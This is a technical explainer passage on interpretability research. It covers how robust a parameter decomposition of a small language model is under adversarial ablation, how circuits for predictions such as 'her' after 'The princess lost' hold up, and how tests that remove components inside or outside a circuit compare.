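Running the adversary from scratch at every training step would take too much compute, so the researchers carry its $r$ values over from one batch to the next and update them three times on each. This persistent adversary could get stuck in a poor local maximum during training, which would make the loss meaningless. So for evaluation, the researchers start with new $r$ values and run many more updates.

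### How robust the decomposition is

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 parts, of which about 10,000 ended up in use. On average, 205 parts were important at each token position.

The decomposition performs fairly well under random ablation. Its prediction error on held-out text was 2.84, compared with 2.71 for the original model, which had reached 2.84 after 27% of its training compute. With only the important parts kept, the error was 2.94, which the original had reached after 12% of that compute.

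The adversary did much more damage. The table shows the divergence from the original model after different numbers of updates.

| Adversary's updates | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model guessing uniformly among the 50,277 vocabulary tokens would have a divergence of at most 10.8. So after 160 updates the ablated model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens, even though the adversary can only weaken parts that the importance function rated as at least partly dispensable. The researchers call the decomposition somewhat robust to about 20 updates and not at all robust to 160.

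They also compared two decompositions that differed only in whether training included the adversarial loss, and report the result as a plot. Adding the loss lowered the prediction error most at small $r$, where the outside parts are almost completely removed. This makes sense because training with random ablations rarely produces such states. At a typical position, about 9,800 of the parts in use are unimportant, and the average of that many uniform draws between 0 and 1 almost always lies between 0.49 and 0.51. Random subsets of the 26-head circuit cluster around 13 heads for the same reason.

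### Circuits built from the parts

To get a circuit for one prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues held the parts fixed and trained new importances on a single prompt, with an objective that favored a high probability for one token and as few parts as possible. One prompt was "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The table gives the probability of "her" for circuits they selected in three ways.

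| Ablations used in selection | Parts | Circuit alone | Random ablation outside | Adversarial ablation outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random | 14 | not given | not given | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

Four updates of the adversary eliminated the prediction, even though the six-part circuit looks like a complete account of it when run alone or tested by random ablation. The circuit has two interpretable pathways. One carries forward the information that "princess" is female, and the other encodes that an object pronoun often follows the verb. Changing one word, to "The lady lost", also exposed some of the incompleteness. The same six parts still predicted "her" when run alone, but its probability under random ablation was only 0.275.

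The researchers infer that the missing parts suppress other pathways, which would otherwise predict different words. They believe the same fault affects much of the circuit-finding literature, because most methods select components without an adversary. Their evidence comes from a few prompts on one small model. The outside test could also be run on the 26-head circuit, by trying the removal of each remaining head from the 118 outside it at every step and keeping the most damaging removal. Ten steps would take 1,135 evaluations, or about 19 minutes at one second each.

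They also criticize the small circuits for often outperforming the full model. This doesn't distinguish the two kinds of circuit, because the 150-part circuit, when run alone, gives "her" a probability of 1.000, which is even further from the full model's 0.586. The selection objective rewards a high probability on the chosen word, so it doesn't penalize exceeding the full model's probability.

### Why full robustness is too strict

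Networks can fit more mechanisms into a layer than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Each inactive mechanism then adds a little interference to the output. Some of these contributions are positive and some negative, so they mostly cancel. An unrestricted adversary can remove the negative ones and keep the positive ones, which changes the output a lot.

Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ to some logit, with random signs. Random masks change the total by about $58\varepsilon$, while an adversary that removes all the negative terms changes it by about $5{,}000\varepsilon$. A circuit could pass this test only by including nearly every part, and then it would explain very little. Bushnaq and colleagues would rather leave such parts out because they think the model isn't really using them.

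To fix this, they make the adversary use the same $r$ values for every text in a batch. The sign of an interference term varies from text to text, so masks that separate the signs on one text are no better than random on another. In the example, if the signs are independent across a batch of 128 texts, the best shared masks change the average total by only about $350\varepsilon$. But a real omission that pushes the output in the same direction on every text keeps its full effect. Sharing the masks across the entire dataset would be better but would take too much compute.

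The divergence of 40.22 came from masks shared across a batch of 128 texts, so sharing masks alone doesn't make the decomposition robust. Either the decomposition has systematic faults, or an adversary with tens of thousands of values to adjust can still fit the quirks of one batch. Applying the same masks to new text would help distinguish these two explanations.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness to demand. They suggest requiring robustness to ablations someone might actually perform, such as removing a model's knowledge of biology. They also concede that the inactive mechanisms slightly affect the output, so a circuit without them is only mostly faithful.

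#### What greedy search could borrow

The greedy search already applies each $K$ to all the sentences and averages over them to compute $F$, so it can't tailor $K$ to a single sentence. It can still exploit chance features of the sample. The persistent adversary in training gets new text at every step. The greedy search could likewise draw new sentences at each step, so that the same sampling error would not keep favoring the same heads. The tester could also run the search on ten of the 15 sentence templates and score the resulting sets on the other five. A gap that disappeared on those five would be a quirk of the wording of the first ten.

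The practical standard could also help testers decide which witness sets matter most. Someone trying to disable name-copying might well remove the three Name Movers, but would have little reason to remove one of the greedy sets, which mix heads from several classes. By this standard, the smaller gap at the Name Movers deserves more attention than the maximum of 3.09.

### Removing components inside or outside the circuit

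Wang and colleagues remove a subset $K$ of the circuit and compare the damaged circuit with the damaged model. In the same notation, the outside test removes a subset $J$ of the components outside the circuit and requires

$$\left|F(M \setminus J) - F(M)\right|$$

to be small for every $J$. If $J$ contains everything outside, this is the faithfulness gap, which is also the inside score at $K = \varnothing$. Otherwise the two tests examine different ablations. The four-component model and the pair of cancelling constants show that they can disagree in either direction.

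| Model | Circuit | Removing subsets inside the circuit | Removing subsets outside the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{S, N_1, N_2, B\}$ | $\{S, N_1, N_2\}$ | Fails at $K = \{N_1, N_2\}$, where the circuit scores 0 and the model 1 | Passes, because the model still scores 1 without $B$ |
| $\{A, +1, -1\}$ | $\{A\}$ | Passes at every $K$ | Fails at $J = \{+1\}$, where the model falls from 1 to 0 |

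In the first model, the outside test never removes the Name Movers, so the backup $B$ stays inactive and the test can't detect it. In the second model, only the outside test can remove one constant and keep the other. A circuit can therefore pass either test and fail the other.

Bushnaq and colleagues discuss a case in which two parts can be removed together but not separately. Their strict condition counts both parts as important, although a single part containing both would be removable. They acknowledge that their test is stricter than it needs to be because they test small parts separately and only afterwards group them into larger components.

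A combined test would remove $K$ from inside the circuit and $J$ from outside it, and compute

$$\left|F(M \setminus (K \cup J)) - F(M \setminus K)\right|.$$

This score is the incompleteness score when $J$ contains every component outside the circuit, and it reduces to the outside test when $K$ is empty. A circuit that scores 0 for every pair is complete in Chang and Bergen's stricter sense, because removing an outside component never changes performance in any ablated version of the model. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small give $2^{144}$ pairs, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, so a tester would again have to search. A greedy search could add either a circuit head to $K$ or an outside head to $J$ at each step.

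Bushnaq and colleagues came close to running this test for one $K$. Their model closes the bracket after "< u , v" with probability 0.547, and they used the adversary to select a circuit of 158 parts for this prediction. They then removed the circuit's five layer 1 attention output parts at the last token. The model's probability for the closing bracket fell to 0.015, while the circuit's probability when run alone stayed at about 1.000. If $F$ is this probability, the incompleteness score is about 0.985, so a circuit selected with an outside adversary can still fail the inside test badly.

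When the adversary chose what to ablate outside the circuit, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the model's 0.015. The researchers take this as a sign that adversarial ablation reveals causes that simpler masking misses. The match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the adversary only looks for ablations that lower the probability. Removing every component outside the circuit is also a permitted choice of $J$, and it left the probability at about 1.000.
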